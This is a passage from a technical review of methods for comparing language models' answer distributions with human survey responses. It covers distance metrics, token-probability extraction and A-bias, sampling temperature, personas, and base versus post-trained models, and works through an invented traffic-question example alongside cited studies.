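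Czolgowski and Iyasele's main finding is that no model did best on its home country. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, had its worst result, 0.436, on the Chinese profiles. They tested only this one question, and Qwen3-4B was also the smallest of the three models, so generalising from this to culture at large would be unwise.

The number of answer options also affects the average distance across questions. Moving 20% of the probability to the next answer on the scale gives a distance of 0.20 with two options, 0.067 with four and 0.022 with ten. A dataset with many yes/no questions will therefore tend to produce larger distances than one with long scales, whatever the model.

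### Questions without an order

The Wasserstein distance is not useful when the answers have no natural order, as with four possible causes of crime. Someone still has to number the answers, and the score depends on the numbering. Merzlyakova and colleagues estimate that only about 40% of OpinionQA's answer sets have a clear order, although the original study treated all of them as ordered. The exact share is partly a matter of judgement. For example, they call a set of answers that runs from fewer women than men, through equal numbers, to more women than men "only weakly ordinal", but others might consider it clearly ordered. Even so, a good part of the published OpinionQA scores must depend on the order in which Pew listed answers that have no natural order.

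The sensible rule is to use the Wasserstein distance when the answers have an order and Jensen-Shannon or TVD when they don't. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) follows this rule for reward models, which developers use in post-training to score possible answers by how much people would prefer them. Elle converted the scores of seven reward models into shares for each answer. The study used the Wasserstein distance for 493 OpinionQA questions with ordered answers, and the Jensen-Shannon distance for PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models. Both distances go into the same formula, one minus the ratio of the distance to its largest possible value, which generalises Santurkar and colleagues' score.

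Dividing by the maximum puts both scores between 0 and 1 but doesn't make them comparable. For the same answers to the same question, Model A scores 0.933 with Wasserstein and 0.793 with Jensen-Shannon. The seven reward models scored between 0.732 and 0.930 against all PRISM respondents, and those figures can't be compared with any OpinionQA score based on Wasserstein. Comparisons within one dataset are safer. On OpinionQA, the reward models' scores tended to put demographic groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, even though the absolute scores differed.

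As a compromise, Merzlyakova and colleagues used the plain average of the Wasserstein and Jensen-Shannon distances for every question. On the traffic question, this gives 0.137 for A, 0.184 for U, 0.225 for B and 0.485 for C. The equal weights are a little misleading because Jensen-Shannon distances are usually larger. The Jensen-Shannon distance makes up nearly three quarters of the total for model C, and it made up about two thirds in the study's free-text condition. On an unordered question, half the weight still goes to the Wasserstein distance, which depends on an arbitrary numbering of the answers. It is hard to see what the average offers over reporting both distances separately.

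The researchers gave three small models the same questions in several formats: multiple choice with the options in different orders, agreement scales of 2 to 10 points, and free text. Keeping the two parts separate showed that changing the order of the options or the length of the scale mainly affected the Wasserstein part, which means the models' answers shifted along the scale. The Jensen-Shannon part was more stable across the multiple-choice and free-text formats.

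The ranking of the models reversed between formats. Mistral-7B was the closest to people in multiple choice and free text and the furthest on the agreement scales, while Gemma-12B did the opposite. Some of this comes from how agreement ratings are converted. The model rates each option separately, and the researchers rescale the average ratings to sum to one. Suppose a model rates the four traffic answers 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The rescaled ratings are 0.5, 0.375, 0.125 and 0, which is a distance of 0.125 from the residents. If the same model had to pick one answer, it might choose "strongly support" every time, and its distance would be 0.333. Merzlyakova and colleagues acknowledge that the lower distances on agreement scales partly reflect this conversion.

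### Splitting the error into mean and spread

Numbered answers have means and standard deviations, which help explain why a distance is large. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports three numbers for each comparison: the gap between the means, the gap between the standard deviations, and the Wasserstein distance. The first is supposed to indicate bias, and the second is supposed to indicate overconfidence or underconfidence. The residents' answers to the traffic question have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.00.

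| | Model A | Model B | Model U | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.87 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0 |
| Mean gap, as a share of the scale | 0.067 | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.067 | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.267 |

Model C has the right mean but no spread, so comparing means alone would give it a perfect score. For the other three models, the gap between the model's mean and people's equals the Wasserstein distance. This happens whenever the gaps in the cumulative shares all have the same sign, as they do when a model is too negative at every boundary. The mean gap is never larger than the Wasserstein distance.

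Gong and colleagues used Wasserstein distance to compare GPT-4o-mini's answers with people's on 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults. They divided respondents into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race, giving 1,680 question-group pairs. For each pair, the model answered 20 times as a single member of the group and once by writing down percentages for the whole group. The written percentages had the lower Wasserstein distance in 77.3% of the pairs, by 0.107 on average. Their mean gap was also lower, by 0.104 of the answer range.

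The repeated single answers had a standard deviation 0.423 below people's on average, while that of the written percentages was 0.042 above. These figures are probably in answer steps, since a standard deviation on a 0-to-1 scale can't exceed 0.5. If the average Wasserstein distance (0.107) and the average gap between means (0.104) given above both use the full length of the scale as their unit, they differ by only 0.003, which is surprisingly little given how much less spread the repeated answers had.

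This is probably because losing spread usually shifts the mean as well. If 60% of a group answers "yes" and the model always does, the model's mean is off by 0.4 of the scale and the Wasserstein distance is also 0.4, even though the model picked the group's most common answer. On a yes/no question the mean determines the standard deviation, so no calculation can distinguish a biased model from an overconfident one. The split is most informative on longer scales, where a model can have the right mean but the wrong spread, as model C does.

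### When the choice of distance changes the ranking

A change of distance can reorder real models as well as invented ones. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, wanted to know whether language models can stand in for cybersecurity staff in surveys. In one experiment they took an earlier study of how 20 practitioners handle security alarms. Six models, including GPT-4o and two small Llama models, had to produce answers for a group of the same size, ten times each. The researchers then scored the answers with the Jensen-Shannon divergence and with the **chi-square divergence**:

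$$\chi^2(P\|Q) = \sum_k \frac{(P(k)-Q(k))^2}{Q(k)}$$

All the models looked close to the practitioners under Jensen-Shannon. The chi-square score produced a "markedly different ranking" and showed large mismatches for most models. Giarimpampa and colleagues explain that the models gave rare answers too much probability, an error that chi-square penalises heavily.

That penalty requires people's shares to be in the denominator, as they are in a later experiment in the paper. On the traffic question, this gives 0.23 for A, 0.30 for U, 0.50 for B and 2.33 for C. Four fifths of B's total comes from "strongly oppose", which B chose 30% of the time and residents 10%. With the model's shares in the denominator instead, U replaces A as the closest to residents, with 0.20, while A gets 0.28, B gets 0.33 and C's score is infinite. A paper that reports a chi-square score therefore has to state its direction,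 as with KL.

The small survey makes the chi-square ranking fragile. With 20 practitioners, an answer chosen by one person has a 5% share. A model that gives that answer a 20% share adds 0.45 to the chi-square. If a second practitioner had chosen it, the model would add 0.10. Some of the questions also used 1-to-5 rating scales, and neither score accounts for the order of the ratings.

The traffic question shows how the ranking depends on what each score penalises most:

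| Score | What it penalises most | Order, closest to people first |
|---|---|---|
| TVD | All misplaced probability equally | A, B and U tied, then C |
| KL(P‖Q) | Too little probability on answers people gave | U, A, B, C |
| KL(Q‖P) | Probability on answers people rarely gave | A, U, B, C |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | Both of these, within limits | U, A, B, C |
| Chi-square, people's shares in the denominator | Probability on answers people rarely gave, with large errors squared | A, U, B, C |
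| Wasserstein | Probability far from where people put it | A, U, B, C |

Model C comes last every time, but a model that always gives the same answer doesn't have to. A hypothetical model D has the residents' shares in reverse order (0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40). Its answers are as divided as the residents', but they lean towards opposing the closure. D is much closer to the residents than C is by TVD, at 0.40 against 0.70, and by Jensen-Shannon, at 0.39 against 0.70. C is closer by Wasserstein, at 0.267 against 0.333.

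Whether C or D is closer to the town depends on what the score is for. C would be more useful to a council that wants to know which way residents lean, and D to a researcher studying how far residents disagree. The choice of metric also affects comparisons with the uniform baseline. In one set of 21 comparisons, base models beat the baseline 20 times on Wasserstein but only 11 times on TVD. The discussion of repeated sampling returns to this result.

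## What do a model's token probabilities say about its distribution?

Every distance so far has taken the model distribution Q as given. The most direct way to get Q is to read it from the probabilities that the model already gives to each possible next **token**, which is a word or piece of a word. Santurkar and colleagues and Durmus and colleagues both turned these probabilities into a distribution over answers:

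1. Write out the question with its options lettered A, B, C and D, and end the prompt with a cue for the answer, such as "Answer:".
2. Run the model once and read the probability of each letter as the next token.
3. Drop every other token.
4. Divide the four probabilities by their total so that they sum to one.

The last step changes little when the letters hold nearly all the probability. Suppose that on the Sunday traffic question they hold only 60% of it:

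| Next token | Probability | After rescaling | What the model goes on to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | 0.40 | Strongly support |
| B | 0.18 | 0.30 | Somewhat support |
| C | 0.12 | 0.20 | Somewhat oppose |
| D | 0.06 | 0.10 | Strongly oppose |
| Sure | 0.20 | dropped | "Sure! I would choose B." |
| I | 0.20 | dropped | "I don't have personal opinions." |

The rescaled letter probabilities match the residents' answers exactly, so every distance is zero. But someone who used this model would see "somewhat support" 38% of the time and a refusal 20% of the time. With refusals left out, the shares of the written answers are 0.30, 0.475, 0.15 and 0.075. Their TVD from the residents' answers is 0.175, barely better than model U's 0.20.

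The total probability on the answer letters limits how misleading the rescaled distribution can be. If that total is *s*, and every reply that starts with a letter has that letter as its final answer, then the TVD between the rescaled letters and the written replies is at most 1 − *s*. Here the limit is 0.40, and the actual distance, counting refusals as an answer, is 0.28. If the letters had 99% of the probability, the distance would be at most 0.01.

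### When the options hold almost nothing

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this total the "option mass" and shows how small it can get. The paper's prompt quoted a reading-comprehension question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asked how many of 100 readers would answer correctly, and allowed only the replies 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the five numbers together had a median probability of about 3 in a quadrillion, because the model began by answering the quoted question. Rescaling the five probabilities to sum to 1 still produced a normal-looking forecast.

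That forecast did no better than guessing. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, it was higher for a question the reader got right than for one the reader got wrong 49% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers then started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" and read the probabilities after those words. The median option mass rose above one half on all nine models they tested with this prompt, and the 49% rose to 62%.

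Rescaled probabilities can still be useful when the option mass is low. In another test by Guo and colleagues, the words "True" and "False" had a median probability of at most 5 in 100 million, yet their rescaled probabilities ranked a model's correct answers above its wrong ones 86% of the time. Guo and colleagues could check whether the rescaled probabilities were useful because their questions had right answers. That check isn't possible for opinion questions, so a researcher who finds a low option mass on one has to look at what the model writes.

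Many models have one token for "A" and another for "A" with a space in front of it. *Mind the Gap: A Closer Look at Tokenization for Multiple-Choice Question Answering with LLMs* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense, 2025) compared the two on knowledge tests with 15 models. The choice of token changed accuracy by up to 11% and changed which model came first. The paper recommends using the token with the space, whereas Santurkar and colleagues measured the probability of the one without it. Results from knowledge tests can't show how far the choice would move an opinion score, but a paper should state which token it used.

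### Interfaces that return only a few tokens

Researchers who run an open model themselves can see the probability of every token. Companies that sell access to a model often return only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, or none. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reported that probabilities were available for at most five tokens from ChatGPT and for none from Gemini. But Shankar and colleagues obtained probabilities from both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash for their 2026 study.

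If an answer's letter is missing from the list of returned tokens, the researcher has to assign it a probability. Santurkar and colleagues used the lower of two values, the probability left over after the listed tokens and the smallest listed probability. Suppose the interface returns A at 0.50, B at 0.30, "Sure" at 0.10, "I" at 0.05 and C at 0.03. D, "strongly oppose", then gets the remaining 0.02. Its true probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.02 and, as with other floors, the choice matters mainly for KL. After rescaling, D adds 0.21 bits to the forward KL from the residents. If its true probability were 0.0001, it would add 0.97 bits.

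Sometimes none of the letters are on the list. This happened with GPT-4 on most questions in one study, until the researchers added the instruction "Please respond with a single letter."

*Survey Response Generation* (2025) describes another way around the problem, which is to restrict the model's vocabulary to the answer options so that every option gets a probability. For single-letter answers, this is the same calculation as rescaling, so it also hides how much probability the letters originally had.

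### A-bias

The GPT-4 problem comes from Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), whose *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* is the most thorough criticism of the token-probability method. They put 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 American Community Survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The US Census Bureau's survey asks for facts such as a person's sex, income and health insurance, and the data covers about 3.2 million people.

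People's answers are spread much more evenly on some questions than on others. The sex question divides them almost in half, while nearly everyone answers "no" to whether the person gave birth in the past year. By contrast, each base model's entropy was similar from question to question, and larger models had higher entropy regardless of the question. The researchers suspected that the models were responding to the letters labeling the answers more than to the answers themselves.

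They tested this by shuffling the answers while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. If a model responds only to content, each letter should get the same average probability over all the orders. **A-bias** is the departure from this for the letter A. With *m* options, and $\bar{O}(\mathrm{A})$ for the average probability of "A",

$$\text{A-bias} = \bar{O}(\mathrm{A}) - \frac{1}{m}$$

Consider a model L that gives the letters A to D probabilities of 0.55, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 whatever they stand for. Its A-bias is 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30. On the traffic question, its answers depend entirely on the order in which the options appear:

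| Order of the options | Strongly support | Somewhat support | Somewhat oppose | Strongly oppose | TVD from residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Reversed | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Average of all 24 orders | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

In the printed order, model L is closer to the residents than model U is, even though it ignores the question. Averaging over every order reveals this, because each answer appears equally often beside each letter. But this takes 24 runs of the model for a question with four options, and 720 for one with six. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used at most 5,000 orders for questions with more options, and at most 50 for OpenAI's models, since OpenAI charges for each query. Using only the printed and reversed orders would take fewer runs, but model L would still put 0.325 on each extreme answer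 and 0.175 on each of the others.

All 43 models showed substantial A-bias. It was strongest in small models, those with a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong in instruction-tuned models as in base models. The researchers guessed that small models favour "A" because it often begins an English sentence. When they replaced the label "B" with "I", another common opening word, small models favoured "I" instead. Less suggestive labels such as R, S and N somewhat reduced the bias towards particular letters but increased the bias towards particular positions in the list.

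After averaging over answer orders, the base models' answers were almost uniform, with a normalised entropy of about 1 on every question, regardless of model size. Most of the differences between base models had evidently come from the answers' labels and order.

Instruction-tuned models showed more variation between questions than base models did, but their answers were still generally more even than people's. Their answers also weren't consistently closer to the census than base models' were. Instruction tuning clearly brought answers closer only among models with more than 70 billion parameters. GPT-4's answers were the closest of all, but they were nearer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

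That last figure compares GPT-4's distance from people with its distance from uniform. It doesn't show whether GPT-4 predicts people better than a uniform guess does. Suppose 90% of people answer "yes" and a model gives "yes" a probability of 60%. The model's TVD is 0.10 from uniform and 0.30 from people, so it fails the study's comparison. But a uniform guess is 0.40 from people, so the model still predicts them better.

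An even spread after averaging over answer orders can also have two causes. The model may give every answer a similar probability in every order, or it may put 99% on a single answer each time, but on a different answer when the order changes. To tell these apart, researchers also need the entropy before averaging.

### Why models seem closest to evenly divided groups

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that near-uniform answers also distort comparisons between groups. If a model gives all *m* options the same probability, its forward KL from a group is log *m* minus the entropy of the group's answers, so it depends only on that entropy. For the town's residents it is 2 − 1.85 = 0.15 bits, which is model U's score from earlier. If the town's cyclists answer 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05, their distance from the same model is 0.74 bits. The distance is larger only because cyclists agree with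 one another more, but a researcher might conclude that the model represents them poorly.

The researchers found this pattern on the census questions, then repeated the analysis on the opinion surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, using the original papers' metrics. Models again appeared closest to the groups whose answers were spread most evenly across the options. This offers a simpler explanation for some of Santurkar and colleagues' results. The models had seemed to reflect the views of people over 65 and widowed people poorly, and those groups had the least even answers among the age and marital-status groups. The base models had seemed closest to people who were on lower incomes, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic, and those groups had the most even answers in their categories.

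The argument is convincing for base models, whose answers are close to uniform, but weaker for large post-trained models. On the American opinion polls, three chat models broke the pattern before their answers were averaged over orders, and they were the three with the most training. OpenAI's models were too expensive to test on those polls. The evidence also concerns default answers, where the prompt doesn't name a group. A study that ranks groups by their closeness to a model can easily check for the problem by ranking the same groups by their closeness to model U. If the two rankings agree, the first may contain no information about the model being studied.

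### The first token and the written answer

After rescaling, the most probable letter can also differ from the answer the model writes. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often this happens for six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They asked each of 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues ten times, with the options in different orders. A separate model, trained on hand-labelled examples, sorted the written replies into the survey's options with 99% accuracy. The researchers then compared each written answer with the most probable letter.

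The highest-ranked letter and the written reply differed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model (7 billion parameters) and 13.3% for the largest (70 billion). Refusals caused many of the mismatches. The smallest model refused about half the questions, and the first token of those refusals didn't indicate which letter would rank highest. A considerable number of mismatches remained among replies that chose an option.

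Telling the model to start with a single letter usually helped, but showing it an example of the format often made things worse. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the 70-billion-parameter model's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt had no example and only told it to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly. Santurkar and colleagues had used the same template.

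Written answers were also more consistent than first tokens across option orders in five of the six models. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found the same on a knowledge test, where the mismatch between first tokens and written answers ranged from 10.2% for a Mistral model to 56.8% for Gemma-7B. Part of the problem was that Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", so its letter came third. Reading the third token made the results slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written answers.

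These rates compare one top choice with another, so they can't be converted into a distance between distributions. A mismatch means little if a model gives two letters probabilities of 0.26 and 0.25. The models are also from 2023 and early 2024, and the mismatch rate fell sharply with size in the Llama 2 family. Guo and colleagues showed in 2026 that newer models can still begin with something other than the requested answer. But they used small and mid-sized open models and an unusually confusing prompt, so their results don't establish how common the mismatch is when a current model gets a plain survey question.

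The usual remedy is to start the model's reply for it. Durmus and colleagues ended their prompt with something like "my answer would be", and *QSTN* (2025), a software toolkit for giving questionnaires to language models, lets researchers add such an opening. In the traffic example, this would probably recover the replies that began with "Sure". It would also force an answer from the 20% that would have been refusals, so researchers need to measure the refusal rate separately.

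### Why researchers still use token probabilities

Reading token probabilities takes less computation than sampling many answers. A single run of the model gives the probability of every option, including rare ones, with no sampling error. Estimating a 50% share with a standard error of one percentage point would take 2,500 sampled answers. The exact probabilities are also convenient for training because the forward KL loss needs one for each option.

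The method also suits base models, which may continue a survey question with another question or an unrelated paragraph instead of an answer. The letters' probabilities are still available in these cases. Researchers can also score each option's wording instead of its letter by averaging the log-probabilities of its tokens. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) does this because its models have no training in following instructions. Scoring the wording avoids A-bias because it doesn't use letters, but a phrase's probability can depend on more than the opinion it expresses.

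The method suits post-trained models less well because they tend to put nearly all the probability on one option, as Jang, Kim and Lee found in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026). Researchers still use it for these models. Shankar and colleagues (2026) applied it to five model families in their study of Asian public opinion, and Liu and colleagues (2026) used it for three post-trained models and the World Values Survey.

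### Reading preferences from inside the model

Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) suspected that models hold information about voters that their next-token probabilities distort. In *Reading Between the Tokens*, they looked for this information in the models' internal activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes before producing its output. They tested seven open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters against surveys from national elections in six countries.

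The method starts with a **probe**, a simple classifier that learns to recognise from a model's activations which party a political statement belongs to. The statements came from voting-advice websites. Each layer of the model contains thousands of units, each adding its own fixed vector to the computation, scaled by how strongly the prompt activates the unit. The researchers selected the vectors that lined up unusually well with a party's probe, or pointed directly away from it, and kept those that affected the probability of the party's name.

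They then gave the model descriptions of voters, such as a retired woman in her sixties with a middle income, and recorded how strongly each description activated each party's vectors. They averaged over many voters and ten wordings to get a distribution for each party, for instance across age groups. They compared this distribution and one built from next-token probabilities with the survey, using Jensen-Shannon distance for unordered traits and Wasserstein distance for ordered ones.

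The activations were often closer to the survey than the token probabilities were, but far from always. The clearest gains were for age, education and employment in the United States and Britain. Results for political views varied by country, and the activations did relatively badly on immigration in Germany. For most countries, the activations beat token probabilities more often in instruction-tuned models than in base models, which fits the idea that post-training distorts the output. Putting the same party statements into the prompt usually did worse than the activation method, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the gains.

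The main measure is a win rate, which counts a tiny improvement the same as a large one. Some of the reported error reductions also depend on a researcher using activations only where they turn out to be better, which nobody can know without the survey results. Ball and colleagues suggest choosing in advance by using activations when the token-probability distribution has a normalised entropy above 0.85. But they developed this rule partly from cases where activations were already known to do better, so it needs testing on new elections.

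A token probability of 0.30 for "B" predicts how often the model will begin its reply with "B". Researchers have to rescale an activation into a share before they can read it as a frequency, and even then, a model whose activations match the electorate may give every user the same answer.

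## What does repeated sampling measure?

Repeatedly sampling a model's answers in separate conversations estimates how often someone who sent the same prompt would get each answer. If the model replies with a single letter and samples from its unaltered probabilities, each answer's share of the samples converges on its token probability before rescaling, so refusals and replies that begin with "Sure" stay in the count.

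### Three ways to collect the answers

The simplest design asks the model to reply with only one of the printed options. For *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) asked Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, 193 World Values Survey questions 500 times each. Short replies are easy to count and show what the model actually writes, but people rarely give a chatbot a list of survey options. The order of the options also still affects the answers. When the researchers reversed the answer scale in half the samples, the average answer moved by about a fifth of the scale.

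In a free-text design, which is closer to ordinary use, the model sees the question without options and answers in its own words. A second model, the judge, then sorts each reply into the survey's categories. This removes the effect of option order but adds the judge's mistakes, which can improve a score. Suppose the judge mis-sorts 19% of replies, spreading them evenly over the three wrong options. Model C, which always answers "somewhat support", would appear to give that answer 81% of the time, and its TVD from the residents would fall from 0.70 to 0.51.

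Researchers can also ask for several answers in one output, such as replies from 30 different residents. Each answer then depends on the ones before it. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models for 1,000 random numbers from each of 15 named probability distributions, both in one reply and in 1,000 separate calls. In one reply, the median model passed a statistical test on 7% of the distributions and the best model on 40%. With separate calls, 10 of the 11 models did not pass the test on any distribution.

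A model writing a list can correct an imbalance in what it has already written, although errors build up again in long lists. Separate calls have no shared memory, so a bias remains however many calls the researcher makes. (The test is strict. With 1,000 draws, a model that should answer "1" 70% of the time fails if it does so 66% of the time.)

Jang and colleagues found a larger contrast with GPT-4o on five simple targets, such as answering A 70% of the time and B 30%. The average TVD from the target was 0.52 when the model gave one answer per call and 0.03 when it listed many answers at once. They class the list as a way of describing a distribution, which seems right, because someone who asks the question once will not see the list. Results from 30-answer lists on opinion questions therefore belong with results from stated percentages.

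### Sampling temperature

The **temperature**, *T*, is a setting that makes a model's choice of tokens more or less random. At *T* = 1 the model samples from its own probabilities. At other settings, as Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) write in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, the probability of option *k* becomes

$$\tilde{p}_k = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

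Here is model A from the Sunday traffic question at several temperatures, with its distances from the residents:

| Temperature | Strongly support | Somewhat support | Somewhat oppose | Strongly oppose | TVD | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.267 |
| 0.5 | 0.118 | 0.735 | 0.118 | 0.029 | 0.435 | 0.169 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.067 |
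| 2 | 0.233 | 0.369 | 0.233 | 0.165 | 0.167 | 0.110 |
| Very high | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.167 |

At a temperature near zero, which amounts to greedy decoding, model A behaves like model C. A single greedy answer can't represent a distribution, because a model that gives its most likely answer half the time produces the same output as one that always gives that answer. Even a temperature of 0.5 more than doubles model A's TVD, so a paper's distances are hard to interpret if it doesn't report the temperature.

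Raising the temperature *T* from 1 to 2 brings model A closer to the residents by TVD but takes it further away by Wasserstein distance, because flattening the distribution pulls the model's mean answer towards the middle of the scale, from 2.2 to 2.33, while the residents' mean is 2.0. Abels and colleagues correct for this shift by multiplying each $p_k^{1/T}$ by $\exp(\beta r_k)$, where $r_k$ is the option's number and they choose β to keep the original mean. For model A at *T* = 2, this lowers the TVD to 0.125 and leaves the Wasserstein distance at 0.067. The correction requires the option probabilities, and choosing *T* requires people's answers to other questions, so changing a setting in a chat interface isn't enough.

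Raising the temperature does little to vary the answers when a model puts nearly all its probability on one of them. On some of Jang and colleagues' targets, GPT-4o's top answer was over a million times as likely as its second. At a temperature of 2, the highest OpenAI allowed, that ratio falls to its square root, which is still more than 1,000 to 1. A 70/30 split would require a temperature near 17.

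Evidence from surveys and rating tasks is consistent with this. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) found that a model's ratings barely changed between temperatures of 0 and 2. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) found that averages and spreads were stable across three temperatures. But when Williams and colleagues raised Phi-3-mini's temperature from 0.6 to 1.0, it came somewhat closer to people, with its average distance falling from 0.235 to 0.213 when it answered as a member of a group. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which compares models with people in operations-management experiments, also found that higher temperatures narrowed the gap. Raising the temperature can evidently help when a model still gives a reasonable probability to answers other than its most likely one.

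High temperatures can make irrelevant tokens too likely, because the setting applies to every token in the vocabulary. Suppose four answer letters share 99.9% of the probability equally and 100,000 irrelevant tokens share the rest equally. At *T* = 2, the irrelevant tokens together get 83%. An even spread over the irrelevant tokens is the worst case, but most models in *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) did give incoherent replies at a temperature of 2. Where replies stayed readable, higher temperatures changed their format and length more than the ratings in them.

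Some interfaces also apply "top-p" sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens up to a chosen total probability. With a limit of 0.9, a model whose probabilities matched the residents' exactly would never answer "strongly oppose".

### Spread that comes from the prompts

Many studies give the model a different **persona**, a short description of a respondent, in each call and pool the answers. The counts then mix variation between personas with variation between repeated answers from the same persona. Jang and colleagues measured the variation within personas by making 50 calls for each combination of 20 OpinionQA questions and five personas. In 57% of the combinations, GPT-4o gave the same answer all 50 times. Nearly all the spread in a study that pools answers across personas must come from the choice of personas.

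Adding personas can bring a model's pooled answers closer to people's. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), models without a persona had an average entropy of 1.24 bits per question, compared with 2.20 for people. Personas based on a different questionnaire raised the models' average to 2.01 bits at the same temperature.

Jang and colleagues also varied the order of the options and the wording of the question between calls, which reduced the TVD from Pew's results by 21%. The extra variety in the answers comes from the model's sensitivity to layout, so it isn't evidence of disagreement between simulated people.

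### Replies that can't be counted

Some replies are refusals, and others fit none of the options. Most researchers drop them and rescale the rest, which is harmless only if every answer is equally likely to be lost. Suppose a model's answers match the residents' exactly, but half of its "oppose" answers are too heavily qualified for the software to classify. The readable answers would then be 47%, 35%, 12% and 6%, a TVD of 0.12 from the residents' answers. As with token probabilities, the error can be no larger than the discarded share, here 15%, so papers should report that share.

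The share of invalid replies can differ a good deal between the models or groups in one study. Williams and colleagues compared Phi-3-mini with OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the same model trained on Reddit posts from particular groups. The version for liberals gave invalid replies 14.4% of the time and the version for men 5.5%, while non-response among people was at most 2.8% in any group. Invalid replies became more common as the temperature rose. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* kept only valid replies, so the improvement it reports at higher temperatures applies only to those replies.

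### Emulating respondents and estimating a population

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of base and post-trained models. They argue that studies of simulated opinion disagree partly because they test two different tasks. In **emulation**, the model answers as one person at a time and the researcher counts the answers, so the model's output must vary. In **estimation**, the model states what share of the population would choose each option, which requires knowledge about the population.

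The study used 59 four-option questions about economic matters from a September 2019 Pew survey. The seven conditions were the American public as a whole, Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and upper-income people. The study used the base and post-trained versions of three open models: Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo-3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

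For emulation, each model gave 100 free-text answers per question. Base models continued an interview transcript in which the participant had first stated their group, and post-trained models were instructed to answer as a participant. A judge model sorted the replies. Its agreement with a member of the research team on 200 replies had a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For estimation, post-trained models wrote percentages once with greedy decoding, and the researchers averaged several attempts from each base model.

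These distances from people are averages over the seven conditions. The Wasserstein distances are in answer steps, so dividing them by three converts them to the 0-to-1 scale used for the traffic question.

| Model | Emulation TVD | Emulation Wasserstein | Estimation TVD | Estimation Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.263 | 0.457 | 0.236 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.703 | 0.213 | 0.422 |
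| Olmo-3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.415 | 0.278 | 0.605 |
| Olmo-3 7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.573 | 0.285 | 0.603 |
| Olmo-3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.443 | 0.223 | 0.460 |
| Olmo-3 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.643 | 0.185 | 0.347 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.142 | 0.267 |
| Uniform baseline | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

The base model was the better emulator in every pair and condition, on both measures. Post-trained models were better at estimation in the Qwen and 32B pairs. In the 7B pair, the two models were about even, and neither did better than the uniform baseline. Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model from Anthropic, gave the best estimates.

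The base models are "better emulators" only in a relative sense, since they beat the uniform baseline on TVD in only 11 of 21 comparisons. All three beat it for Democrats and very liberal people, and none did for Republicans or very conservative people. This split probably reflects differences between the groups more than differences in how well the models emulated them. The base models' errors stayed between 0.22 and 0.30, while the baseline's error rose to 0.34 for very liberal people, whose answers were less evenly spread.

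Base models had a lower Wasserstein distance than the uniform baseline in 20 of the 21 comparisons. Dividing Wasserstein distance by TVD gives the average number of steps that misplaced probability has to move, which is 1.6 to 1.7 for the base models and 2.1 for the baseline. The base models misplaced about as much probability as the baseline, but put it closer to the right answer. The post-trained models had a higher TVD than the baseline in all 21 emulation comparisons.

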